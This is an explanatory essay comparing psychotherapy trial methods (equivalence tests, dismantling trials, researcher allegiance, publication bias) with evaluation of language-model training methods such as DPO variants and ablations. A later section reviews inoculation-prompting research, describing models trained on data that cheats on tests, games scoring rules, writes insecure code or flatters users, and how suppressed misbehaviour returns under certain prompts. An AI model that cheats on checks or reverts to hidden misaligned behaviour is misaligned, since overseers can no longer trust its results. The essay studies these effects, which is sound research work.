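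Sanders's own meta-analysis covers 165 head-to-head trials with 13,370 patients, published between 1980 and 2021. At the end of treatment, CBT did better than other kinds of therapy by 0.19 on the main symptoms (interval 0.09 to 0.29), but not significantly better on secondary symptoms or on general measures such as well-being. Sanders then measured the size of the gap between any two treatments, regardless of which did better. The gap averaged 0.24 when both treatments belonged to the same family, such as two versions of CBT, and 0.28 when they came from different families, which is not a significant difference. He concludes that individual treatments differ in their effects but that families of therapy do not.

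The claim about families fits what Wampold and colleagues found with their similarity ratings. The claim about individual treatments is less well supported than it appears. The median trial had 65 patients, which gives an effect size a standard error of about 0.25, so chance alone would produce an average unsigned gap of about 0.20. Sanders says his unsigned averages are upper limits, but he also compares them with 0.24, the smallest difference he thinks a patient would notice, and treats them as practically significant.

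Sanders's random-sign test also has a problem. It attributes 94% of the spread to true differences, with a standard deviation of 0.29. For chance to contribute only the other 6%, a typical trial would need about 700 patients, but the largest had 440. Averaging several measures per trial makes each result more precise, but not precise enough at the correlations he assumed between measures. Some of the extra spread is probably real, since Marcus and colleagues found it as well, but true differences probably account for much less than 94% of the total.

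The results by disorder should be read with the same caution. For main symptoms at the end of treatment, the average unsigned gap was 0.18 in depression trials, 0.29 in anxiety trials and 0.35 in trauma trials. In trials of median size, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one for depression. Chance is less likely to explain the trauma figure, unless those trials were unusually small. Sanders suggests that reviewers may have tended to conclude that therapies work equally well because so many of their trials were about depression, which seems plausible. He also rated 88% of the trials he included as having a high risk of bias, so all of these numbers could change.

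### Why a tie is not equivalence

"No significant difference" means that chance could explain the gap between two arms. It is evidence of equality only if the trial would probably have detected a difference worth having. A trial's chance of detecting a true difference of a given size is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal arms and the usual 5% threshold, the number of patients needed in each arm is about

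*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

which is the formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used for training runs, with 0.84 in place of 1.28 because the target is 80% instead of 90%. Detecting a difference of 0.8 takes about 25 patients per arm. Detecting 0.2 takes about 392, because a difference a quarter of the size needs sixteen times as many.

A therapy can beat a waiting list by about 0.7 standard deviations, and a small trial will usually detect that. Two good therapies might differ by only 0.2, and a trial with 32 patients per arm, the median in Sanders's collection, has about a 12% chance of detecting that difference. Even the largest trial in the collection was too small to have an 80% chance. A tie between two therapies in a trial of this size therefore gives almost no evidence about whether they differ by 0.2.

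Suppose such a trial finds a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.44 to 0.54. The trial can't rule out that one therapy beats the other by half a standard deviation, which is as large as the overall benefit of therapy over usual treatment.

Researchers who want to show that two treatments are equally good need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. Their null hypothesis is that the treatments differ by at least this margin, rather than the usual one that they don't differ at all. They reject it, and conclude that the treatments are equivalent, if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because the test checks each side separately at the 5% level. If researchers only need to show that one treatment,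 such as a cheaper therapy, isn't worse than the other by more than the margin, they check just that side, which is called a non-inferiority test.

With a margin of 0.24, a trial needs about 300 patients per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. With a margin of 0.5, it needs only about 70 per arm, but a therapy could then lose nearly all of the usual advantage over ordinary care and still count as equivalent. Researchers therefore need to set the margin before they see the data and justify it by what matters to patients.

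Pooling trials in a meta-analysis can provide the sample sizes that single trials lack. Sanders's comparison of CBT with other therapies can be tested for equivalence using his 0.24 as the margin. On the general measures at the end of treatment, the difference was 0.05 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.16). The whole interval lies inside the margin, so the treatments are equivalent on average by this standard. On the main symptoms, the interval was 0.09 to 0.29, which excludes zero but extends past the margin. CBT is ahead there, but it is not yet clear whether the difference is large enough to matter.

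### Rival ways of training a model

Developers of language models also have competing methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Since DPO appeared in 2023, researchers have published more than twenty variants, most of which change the formula that training minimizes. The papers tend to report improvements, but each uses its own choice of model, data and test.

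*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares plain DPO with 19 variants. Each method was used to train the same model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, on the same data, five times with different seeds. The models were then tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Plain DPO solved 49.8% of them. None of the variants did significantly better, and one, SimPO, did significantly worse, at 38.2%.

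The best variant, ORPO, solved 53.9%, 4.1 points more than plain DPO. Its p-value of 0.013 would count as significant in a single comparison. But with 19 comparisons, as in a trial with many outcomes, at least one false success is likely. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This lowered the threshold to 0.0026, so ORPO's advantage over plain DPO was not significant.

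The correction was reasonable, but with five runs per method hardly any variant could pass it. Li writes that five seeds gave 80% power to detect a *d* of 0.8, but the formula above calls for 25. The standard deviation is the spread between runs of one method, typically about 2 points. With five runs per method, a variant would need a lead of about 2 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of passing the ordinary threshold, and more than 3 to have the same chance of passing the corrected one. ORPO led by 2.5 standard deviations. If that were its true advantage, it would have had less than an even chance of passing the corrected threshold. Eight runs of each method would probably have been enough, but the best of 19 results is likely to be partly luck, so the true advantage may be smaller than 4.1 points.

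A software fault that affected these 100 runs makes the result even harder to interpret. The program that ordered the training examples ignored the seed, so many runs that should have been independent were copies of one another. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with exactly the same training error. Yet Li reports test scores that vary between seeds for all 20 methods, and doesn't explain the variation in those 12. The p-values could therefore be too high or too low.

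After repairing the fault, Li retrained the same model with five methods, using three seeds for each. The five included IPO, a variant of DPO, but not ORPO. The IPO runs scored 52.0%, 52.2% and 52.5%, and the plain DPO runs scored 48.2%, 49.4% and 49.6%. Three runs per method are too few to prove much, but every IPO run beat every DPO run, which is a good reason not to conclude from the earlier tie that the methods are equally good.

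Li found that the ranking of methods changed with model size. Five methods were tested at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Of these, ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions came first on the smaller model, with 54.4%, but last on the larger one, with 76.4%. SimPO went from last to first, scoring 85.8% on the larger model. Li did not repeat the larger runs after repairing the fault, so each of those scores is in effect the result of one run.

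SimPO's rise also depended on the scoring rule. Li marked an answer correct only if it was in the required format. Under a more lenient rule, SimPO scored 81.0% on the larger model and came fourth of the five, while plain DPO led with 85.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning fell from first to last under both rules, so that part of the reversal is more convincing. A developer who chose a method by testing it on a small model could well have chosen a poor one for the larger model.

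School mathematics is very different from alignment, so two methods that tie on it might still differ in how often the resulting models deceive a user or refuse a reasonable request. In Li's results, the gap between methods depended heavily on the test. After the repair, the five methods and a sixth, a form of reinforcement learning, were up to 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, but their averages on three tests of general reasoning were within half a point of each other. Therapies similarly differ on the main symptoms but little or not at all on other outcomes.

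Ivison and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing alignment by including truthfulness in their comparison of DPO with PPO, an older method that scores the model's own answers during training. PPO outperformed DPO by up to 1.2% in general domains, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. If that holds for other safety outcomes, developers have more to gain from improving their preference data than from changing their training method.

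The developer whose model corrects users' errors also has a near tie, with her method correcting 70% of errors and the rival 68%. To claim that the two are equally good, treating any difference under 3 points as unimportant, she needs about eight training runs of each if the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, and about thirty if it is 4. If she can't do that many runs, she can still pick the cheaper method, as long as she doesn't report them as equal. She would also need a different margin for each kind of failure. Three points may be harmless for missed corrections, but if a model now gives dangerous advice in 1% of answers, a method that tripled the rate to 3% would still fall within the margin.

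## Finding which ingredient does the work

Two therapies can work equally well for different reasons, so equal results don't establish Rosenzweig's conclusion that something they share must be responsible. Depression affects how people think, what they do and how they get on with others, and an improvement in one of these can spread to the rest. One therapy might begin with a patient's thoughts and another with her marriage, and both could lead to the same recovery. Different results wouldn't rule out a shared cause either. Even if hope and a sympathetic therapist produced all of the improvement, some therapies might work better because they supplied more of both.

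Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019) reviewed the evidence in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* and concluded that nobody had yet shown that any ingredient, common or specific, causes recovery. They argue that there may be many ways to reach the same outcome.

### The contextual model and the alliance

Wampold's contextual model is the most developed version of the idea that common factors produce most of therapy's benefit. He contrasts it with a medical model, in which a therapy contains a specific ingredient that repairs a specific fault, such as a distorted way of thinking. In the contextual model, the patient and therapist first form enough of a bond to work together. Therapy then helps in three ways. The patient has a genuine relationship with someone who cares, which may matter most to people who have few such relationships. She gets an explanation of her problem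 and a plan for dealing with it, which give her hope. She also does something healthy as part of the plan, such as seeing friends again or questioning her gloomier thoughts.

The model therefore includes specific techniques, which make the explanation convincing and give the patient something useful to do. But it shouldn't matter much which techniques the therapist uses, as long as the therapist and patient both believe in the treatment. Removing one of several techniques from a therapy should do little harm.

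Supporters of common factors most often point to the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement about the goals and tasks of therapy. In 2011 Horvath and colleagues pooled about 200 studies and found that patients with a stronger alliance had better outcomes. The alliance accounted for 7.5% of the variance in outcome, a correlation of about 0.27.

Improvement may cause a good alliance, rather than the other way round. If researchers measure the alliance at the fifth session and depression at the sixteenth, a patient may already have felt better by the fifth session and liked her therapist more as a result. *Understanding how and why psychotherapy leads to change* (Kazdin, 2009) cites two studies in which careful measurement showed that a good alliance could follow improvement. Something else may also cause both the alliance and the improvement.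 A person who gets on easily with others will probably get on with a therapist, and may recover sooner because she has friends to help her.

Newer studies measure alliance and symptoms repeatedly and separate a patient's usual level of alliance from its ups and downs. Zilcha-Mano reviewed these studies in 2017 and concluded that a rise in alliance may come before a fall in symptoms. Separating the two accounts for stable traits such as sociability, but not for events during treatment. A new job, for example, could make a patient warmer in her sessions this week and less depressed next week. An experiment could rule that out by randomly assigning some therapists to strengthen the alliance and others to keep it steady. Cuijpers and colleagues consider such a trial ethically difficult but not impossible.

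### Why the percentages don't work

Many therapists know a pie chart that Lambert published in 1992. It attributes 40% of patients' improvement to events outside therapy, 30% to common factors, 15% to expectation and 15% to specific techniques. These were rough impressions from the literature, and no data support the exact figures. In 2012, Cuijpers and colleagues tried to calculate such shares from trials of supportive counselling. Their split was close to the one already described for depression, with specific factors contributing least. But most of the trials had a considerable risk of bias, and the difference between counselling and other therapies depended heavily on which treatment the researchers favoured. Cuijpers now advises against using any meta-analysis to estimate the shares.

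Better trials would not entirely solve the problem, because the ingredients may depend on one another. Suppose a good relationship alone improves patients' scores by 4 points, a set of exercises alone by 2, and the two together by 10, perhaps because patients do the exercises properly only for a therapist they trust. The exercises add 2 points without the relationship and 6 with it, so their share of the total could be calculated as either 20% or 60%. *The misleading Dodo Bird verdict* (de Felice, Giuliani and colleagues, 2019) reports a related problem, that common and specific factors tend to occur together, so analyses that treat them as independent cannot divide the variance between them.

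Variance explained is also a poor measure of importance. If every therapist in a study were equally warm, warmth would explain none of the differences between patients, even if nobody could recover without it.

### Taking a therapy apart

Researchers can test an ingredient directly by randomly assigning patients to a therapy with or without it. In a dismantling trial, they remove an ingredient from an established treatment, and in an additive trial, they add one. If the patients who get the ingredient do better, it probably contributed to their improvement.

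The best-known trial of this kind, by Jacobson and colleagues in 1996, compared three treatments in 150 depressed outpatients. Cognitive therapy rests on the theory that negative thoughts, and the deeper beliefs behind them, keep people depressed. Patients in the first arm got only behavioural activation, in which the therapist helps the patient plan and carry out rewarding activities. Patients in the second arm also learned to notice and question their negative thoughts. Those in the third got the full therapy, which works on the deeper beliefs as well. The same four therapists treated patients in all three arms, so having different therapists could not explain a difference in results between the arms.

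The full therapy did no better than either reduced version at the end of treatment or six months later. Behavioural activation alone also changed negative thinking as much as the full therapy did. These results were a problem for the theory. *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, 2013) credits the trial with helping to revive behavioural treatments for depression.

The tie is not good evidence for common factors, though, because all three arms included a specific technique on top of the common factors. With about 50 patients per arm, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The tie also doesn't rule out that patients recovered because their thinking changed. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy*, a research agenda for CBT, points out that behavioural activation may work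 by changing how patients think. For example, someone who expects to hate a party but goes and enjoys it learns that her expectations can be wrong.

### What the pooled trials show

Ahn and Wampold combined 27 such comparisons in 2001. The reduced treatments did better than the full ones by 0.20 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ahn and Wampold concluded that specific ingredients contribute little.

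Bell and colleagues later collected 66 trials with 3,244 patients and analysed the two designs separately. In the 30 dismantling trials, full treatments did better on the main symptoms by only 0.01 at the end of treatment (interval −0.11 to 0.12). In the additive trials, the extra component gave an advantage of 0.14, which rose to 0.28 at follow-up (0.24 without one outlying trial). The advantage at the end of treatment was the same whether or not the component came with extra sessions, so longer treatment doesn't seem to explain it.

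The two designs may give different results because researchers tend to add components they believe in and remove ones they suspect are useless. Ten of the dismantling trials removed the eye movements from a trauma treatment called EMDR, and researchers seem to have designed many of those trials to debunk the eye movements. But the other 20 dismantling trials also had an average effect of 0.01, so the EMDR trials don't account for the result.

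Single trials of this kind are nearly always too small. Bell and colleagues reasoned that one component could plausibly contribute an effect size of about 0.24, half of a therapy's usual advantage over a placebo. An arm needs more than 250 patients to detect that reliably. The average trial had 23 per arm, which gives it about a 13% chance of detecting it. A 2019 review of 16 component trials for depression, also led by Cuijpers, found that full treatments outperformed versions missing a component by 0.21. All but one of the trials had at most 19% of the patients needed to detect a difference of that size. Three trials did find that therapy aimed at negative thoughts worked better when behavioural activation was added. That fits with what Jacobson's team found, but only one of the 16 trials had a low risk of bias.

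Pooling trials solves the problem of size but averages the effects of different components. If one component in five improved outcomes by half a standard deviation and the other four had no effect, the average would be 0.10 standard deviations, which is inside the interval for the dismantling trials. The order of the sessions can also mislead, because patients tend to improve most in the first few weeks. Whatever the therapist does first may therefore look like the active ingredient, and whatever comes later may look unnecessary.

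### Showing how an ingredient works

Even a clear win for one component leaves open how it helps. Psychologists call a variable a mediator if it statistically accounts for the link between a treatment and its outcome. A mediator may only be standing in for the real cause, so Kazdin sets out seven requirements for showing that it is part of the mechanism. For the claim that cognitive therapy relieves depression by reducing negative thoughts, they would be roughly these:

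- Therapy reduces negative thoughts, and patients whose thoughts change more also recover more.
- Other candidates, such as the alliance, do not explain the recovery equally well.
- Other researchers find the same thing with other patients.
- An experiment that changes the thoughts directly also changes the depression.
- The thoughts change before the depression lifts.
- A larger change in thoughts brings a larger recovery.
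- There is a plausible account, which researchers can test, of the steps from one to the other.

Most studies don't establish whether patients' thoughts or symptoms changed first, many because they measure both only at the end of treatment. Studies that measured symptoms earlier in treatment found that some patients improved before their therapists had begun the cognitive techniques. Kazdin concludes that changes in thinking, at least as the theory first described them, are not necessary for recovery.

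Cristea and colleagues (2015) pooled 26 studies and found that CBT generally reduced dysfunctional thinking no more than other therapies or antidepressants did. Perhaps every effective treatment works by changing thoughts, or perhaps dysfunctional thinking is just another symptom that fades as depression lifts. Knowing which improves first would help to choose between these explanations but wouldn't settle the question, because thinking could improve before depression lifts without causing it to lift.

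Kazdin compares this with research on smoking. Researchers showed that smoking causes lung cancer well before they could explain how. They later found that a chemical in smoke, benzo[a]pyrene, causes mutations at the same places in DNA that are damaged in lung cancer cells. No one has found a similarly specific mechanism by which liking one's therapist leads to fewer panic attacks.

### Ablation

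Machine learning researchers call their version of a dismantling trial an ablation. They remove one component from a training method, retrain the model from the same starting point and compare the results. This is usually much easier than dismantling a therapy. Developers can shuffle the training examples so that no component always comes first, and they can test every combination of components. Three components make eight combinations, and training each combination five times takes 40 runs. Each component is present in 20 runs and absent from the other 20, so all 40 help to estimate its effect. Testing combinations also reveals components that work only together, like the exercises and the trusting relationship in therapy.

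Removing components one at a time takes less work but can miss a lot. If two components have the same effect, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the developer may conclude that she needs neither.

She can also meet several of Kazdin's requirements more directly than a psychologist, who can't easily vary how likeable a trial's therapists are. To find out whether longer answers explain her model's improvement, she can train one copy on long answers without corrections, and another on corrections that are no longer than the model's original answers. If the first copy corrects no more errors than the original model and the second corrects nearly as many as the fully trained one, length is not the explanation. She can also save the model at intervals to see whether answer length or error correction changed first, or vary the number of corrections in the training data to look for a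 gradient.

### Inoculation prompting

An ablation can show that a component matters without showing that it works for the reason its inventors had in mind. Inoculation prompting is an example. Models often learn something unwanted from training data along with something useful. For instance, some of the programming solutions in the data may cheat on the tests meant to check them. Improving the data or the checking can be difficult or expensive, as Anthropic notes in its account of the method. Tan and colleagues (2025) and Wichers and colleagues (2025), in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*, proposed keeping the flawed data and adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They reported that the model shows much less of that behaviour when the developer removes the instruction after training.

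In one demonstration, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. They told the model in the training prompt that it always spoke Spanish. When they left this out after training, the model answered in capitals but in English.

The usual explanation is that training changes a model only as far as its answers differ from those in the data. If the instruction already makes the model answer in Spanish, the model has little left to learn about Spanish. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to write in capitals, so the model has to learn that from the data. If this explanation is right, an instruction that brings out a trait more strongly before training should suppress it better afterwards, and Wichers and colleagues found this pattern. In one case the instruction brought out more of the trait than the training data contained, and training then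 reduced the trait. In the discussion of a forum post called *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the research team gave this explanation as the likely reason the method works. The team had first expected the method to work by making the bad behaviour count as following instructions.

A more mundane explanation is also possible. Suppose every training prompt begins with the same sentence about honey. The model may learn to behave like the training data when it sees that sentence, and mostly as it did before when it doesn't. The trained behaviour would then seem to have disappeared in any test without the sentence. An instruction could have this effect without asking for the unwanted trait, and it would suppress useful traits too.

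### The replication

Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* by repeating seven experimental setups from the two original papers. As a placebo, they trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus or a statement that the model was a perfume designer in New York. They also trained models with many rewordings of the inoculation prompt, often thousands, so that its meaning stayed the same but its wording varied.

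The table gives their own ratings of how clearly each effect appeared. In the setups with medical advice, insecure code and gamed scoring, the "wanted" trait was the narrow bad behaviour in the data, and the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment.

| What the data taught | Irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits | Inoculation also weakened the wanted trait | Rewording restored some of the wanted trait |
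|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Gaming a stated scoring rule | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Code that cheats on tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic forum replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

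Rewording usually had a drawback. With French and playful answers, it brought back most of the French and only a little of the playfulness, as a developer would want. But it eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment with insecure code, and removed most of it with gamed scoring. The irrelevant prompts didn't always suppress traits. In the Spanish experiment, they made both traits carry over better to new kinds of questions, which the duller explanation doesn't predict.

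Riché and Warncke use the word conditionalization for behaviour that a model shows much more strongly when a particular pattern from training is present. They think this happens in two ways. An irrelevant prompt can make everything the model learns depend on that prompt. An inoculation prompt also has some of this general effect, but it makes the unwanted trait more dependent on the prompt because it contains a request for that trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn the trait as a general habit. They think the second process accounts for most of the benefit when the method succeeds, and that the direction of the original findings still holds. But some of the measured benefit comes from the first process. They could not determine how much, and the amount seemed to vary a great deal between setups.

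Each point in their graphs comes from one training run, and Schreiber and Goldstein had found that emergent misalignment can appear with one random seed and not with another. In the insecure-code setup, only one irrelevant prompt clearly reduced misalignment, and that may have been luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the pattern across several setups.

The rewording test has its own weakness, which Riché and Warncke acknowledge. Varying the wording may loosen the tie to the prompt, but it may also slow the inoculation, so either could explain a lost benefit. A fuller test would vary the two ingredients, fixed wording and the request for the trait, independently. Four groups of models would get, respectively, a fixed inoculation prompt, a reworded one, a fixed irrelevant prompt, and a different irrelevant prompt for each example. If fixed wording explains the whole effect, only the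 two fixed prompts should suppress the trait. If the request explains it, only the two inoculation prompts should. Riché and Warncke's main comparisons cover the first three groups. With five seeds each, all four would take 20 runs.

Some inoculation prompts also fail to isolate anything. If the data teaches insecure code and the prompt says to write insecure code, the model may already do everything the data could teach it. Training then teaches it very little, so emergent misalignment stays low. At the other extreme, the prompts tested in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. Measuring the model's behaviour under each prompt before training would catch both problems.

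### Evidence that the content matters

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* adds evidence that asking for the trait has an effect beyond that of a placebo. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to 0.2% or 0.3%, and prompts that asked for the trait reduced it more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during the test. If training had merely tied the bad behaviour to that prompt, the behaviour should have returned in full when the prompt was present.

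The behaviour may still be there, however. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models became broadly misaligned again when told that they were evil, and to some degree when told only that they wrote insecure code. Even a prompt about writing secure code had this effect. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if it produces activity inside the model similar to that produced by the original instruction. Similar wording is only part of the explanation. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts would not see the behaviour return.

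Suppressing a bad habit may also not teach a good one. The developer who wants her model to correct users' errors might try inoculating it against agreeing with false claims. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested this on questions about greatest common divisors, where the model had to reject a user's false claim and give the right answer. The method mainly suppressed agreement and rarely produced a real correction. If the developer measured only how often her model agreed with false claims, the training would look successful.

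## Limiting the influence of researchers' preferences

The two teams that proposed inoculation prompting were also the first to test it. Other researchers later found that some of the measured benefit came from a different source than the inventors had in mind. This can happen without dishonesty, because someone who expects a method to work tends to check disappointing results for mistakes but accept pleasing ones. Psychologists use the term "researcher allegiance" for a researcher's prior belief in one of the treatments being tested. It is common in their field, since the people willing to spend years on a therapy trial are often those who invented or practise the therapy.

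### How reviewers score allegiance

Reviewers usually judge allegiance from the published report of a trial. Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013), in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*, scored each treatment from 0 to 3. A treatment got 0 if the trial's authors only mentioned that the trial would include it, 1 if they described earlier evidence for it as mixed, and 2 if they cited evidence that it worked better than nothing. It got 3 if they predicted that it would beat the other treatment, if they described it in detail, or if one of them had developed it. The raters then subtracted the lowest score in each trial from the others, so a team that believed equally in both treatments counted as having no relative allegiance.

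One weakness of the method is that researchers write their reports after seeing the results. A team whose therapy did better in the trial may describe it more favorably than they would have beforehand, and the rater would then mistake an effect of the result for a cause of it.

### How a preference can change a result

Researchers can favour a therapy by testing it against a weak version of its rival. *Biases in research*, by Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues, describes a trial that compared CBT with psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with post-traumatic stress disorder. The CBT therapists had five days of training from a world expert on the disorder, while the psychodynamic therapists had two days from one of the study's authors. The researchers also did not let the psychodynamic therapists address the trauma directly, although existing psychodynamic treatments for the disorder do so.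 Checking the sessions against the treatment plan would not have exposed this restriction as a fault, because it was part of the plan.

Their second example, a 2009 trial for borderline personality disorder, also involves the choice of outcome. Therapists with a diploma in CBT gave both cognitive therapy and supportive therapy, after three two-day workshops in cognitive therapy and ten hours of role play in supportive therapy. The treatments did not differ significantly on the primary outcome. The researchers also ran 39 tests on secondary outcomes, six of which favoured cognitive therapy, and emphasised such differences in their conclusion. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so cognitive therapy may have had a real advantage on some measures. But the tests overlapped, and the therapists knew cognitive therapy much better than supportive therapy.

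Leichsenring and colleagues may have a preference too. Several of them work at psychoanalytic institutions, and the favoured treatment in both trials was a form of CBT. But they also describe a trial of marital therapy that favoured the insight-oriented treatment, whose manual included helpful general techniques that the behavioural manual left out.

When the same therapists give both treatments, as in the 2009 trial, a gifted therapist can't help only one arm. But therapists may show more conviction when they give the treatment they prefer. Falkenström's team found that only one of 39 trials with this design had measured the therapists' preferences. In five, the therapists had more training in the treatment that the researchers favoured, and about two-thirds of the reports didn't include how much training the therapists had in each. Falkenström's team would rather use two teams of therapists,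 each expert in its own treatment, in friendly competition. But each therapist's patients would then all be in one arm, so the trial would need more therapists.

### How much difference allegiance makes

The best-known estimate, also the largest, comes from *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues, 1999), a review of 29 studies that compared treatments. The reviewers rated allegiance from the researchers' publications, the opinions of colleagues who knew them well, and the researchers' own statements. The studies differed in which treatment did better and by how much, and the three ratings together explained 69% of that variance. The figure does not apply to differences between individual patients.

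Later estimates are much lower. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, pooled 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome. Squaring this gives about 7% of the variance, a tenth of the earlier 69%. Overfitting explains little of the drop, because correcting for the use of three ratings on only 29 studies still leaves about 65%.

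The way allegiance was rated may explain this. Colleagues probably know more about a researcher's beliefs than a stranger can learn from an article. If so, estimates based on articles alone are too low. But Luborsky's team collected its ratings after the trials had finished, and researchers may believe in a therapy more after it has won, which would make 69% too high. Neither explanation is certain, since Munder and colleagues found a similar association however reviewers had assessed allegiance. They also found that the association varied with the reviewers' own belief that allegiance biases trials.

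In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) examined 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses that compared therapy with control conditions such as waiting lists and usual care. They counted a trial as allegiant if, for instance, one of its authors had developed the therapy or trained the therapists. The odds ratio in favour of therapy was 1.31 times as large in allegiant trials as in other trials (interval 1.03 to 1.66), which is equivalent to about 0.15 standard deviations. When an author had developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists, the odds ratio was 2.39 times as large, but the interval was wide (1.15 to 4.99). An increase of 2.39 times is equivalent to almost half a standard deviation, about as much as therapy's whole advantage over usual treatment.

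But in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, the allegiant trials found smaller effects than the others. Twenty-two of the meta-analyses covered CBT, and in those trials allegiance made no significant difference, so the overall result depends heavily on the remaining eight.

In a recent German dispute, a scientific board concluded that humanistic therapy, a family of approaches centred on an empathic relationship and the client's own experience, lacked enough evidence, so accredited therapists there cannot claim payment for it. Many of the trials had used humanistic therapy only as a control for something else. Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues reanalysed 50 of the board's studies in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (2025). In studies where the researchers' allegiance was against humanistic therapy, it trailed the other therapies by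 0.32 standard deviations at the end of treatment and 0.37 at follow-up, compared with 0.13 and 0.16 in the remaining studies.

Allegiance mattered in two of the five outcome comparisons, and Schünemann and colleagues concluded that there was no clear evidence of an effect. But the estimated effect on symptoms was about the same at both times, 0.18 and 0.21, although only the difference at follow-up was significant. The nonsignificant result therefore looks more like a lack of precision than evidence that allegiance was harmless.

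### Do researchers simply favour what works?

A psychologist who has read the trials may prefer a therapy because it is better. Winter (2010) writes in *Allegiance revisited* that differences between therapies may almost disappear once reviewers adjust for allegiance, the researchers' own preference for a therapy. If that preference reflects good judgement, the adjustment removes a real difference. Berman and Reich (2010) therefore warn in *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* against treating a possible confounder as a proven cause.

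The objection is somewhat persuasive for the 39 trials with shared therapists, because many of them compared a favoured therapy with supportive therapy, which may really be less effective. In these trials, each extra point of relative allegiance was associated with an extra 0.10 standard deviations in the favoured treatment's lead, or 0.30 for the maximum gap of three points.

Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested the objection that researchers simply favour what works. They used only comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy, which they took to be equally effective. If the objection were right, researchers' preferences should not predict the results of these comparisons. Allegiance still explained 12% of the variance in results across 29 comparisons from 20 studies. The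 results varied little, so this was a small amount. The test also depends on the therapies being equally effective, and reviews of trauma treatments disagree about whether they are.

Evidence about trial quality supports the same conclusion. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, a 2011 meta-analysis of 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress, found a stronger link between allegiance and outcome in trials with weaker methods. Differences in how well researchers had designed the two treatments accounted for part of the link. A preference based on sound judgement should predict results in good trials as well as poor ones. Dragioti's team likewise found an allegiance effect in trials that hadn't checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as intended, and none in trials that had, although the two estimates overlap. Allegiance probably biases trials, mostly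 where the design allows it, and by much less than the 69% figure suggests.

### Trials that nobody publishes

After a trial ends, researchers' preferences can also influence whether they publish a disappointing result. In *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment*, Driessen, Hollon and colleagues (2015) listed trials of therapy for major depression that the US National Institutes of Health had funded from 1972 to 2008, then looked for the resulting papers. Of the 55 grants that had led to a trial, 13 had produced no publication. Journals had rejected manuscripts from two of these. Some of the other investigators said that the findings hadn't seemed interesting enough or that other work had got in the way.

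Driessen's team obtained the data from 11 of the 13. Compared with control conditions, therapy had an effect of 0.52 in 20 published trials and 0.20 in six unpublished ones. The team put the combined effect at 0.39, a quarter below the published figure. That correction may be too large, because their method gave the unpublished trials about two-fifths of the weight, although those trials had only a sixth of the patients. Weighting by the number of patients gives about 0.47. On these figures, the published trials overstate the effect by between a tenth and a third. The gap between published and unpublished trials could also be due to chance (p = 0.07).

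Readers can miss negative results even when they are published, as de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) found in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*. Of 142 papers on psychotherapy for depression, 49 had negative results, but only 12 abstracts concluded that therapy had done no better than the control. Other researchers cited the positive trials nearly twice as often as the negative ones. The team couldn't establish each trial's planned primary outcome, so it couldn't say which abstracts were misleading, but someone who reads only abstracts will get too favourable a picture.

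### How well the remedies work

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposed allegiances run a trial together, and each side can object if the other proposes a weak version of its treatment. The evidence that this limits the influence of researchers' preferences is mostly indirect. In six of the trials in Falkenström's collection, the researchers tried to balance or measure their therapists' preferences, and none of these teams favoured one treatment. In the other trials, the average gap in the researchers' allegiance was 2.1 points out of 3. The teams that most needed to balance or measure therapists' preferences hadn't done so, and we can't tell from these trials how well it would have worked for them.

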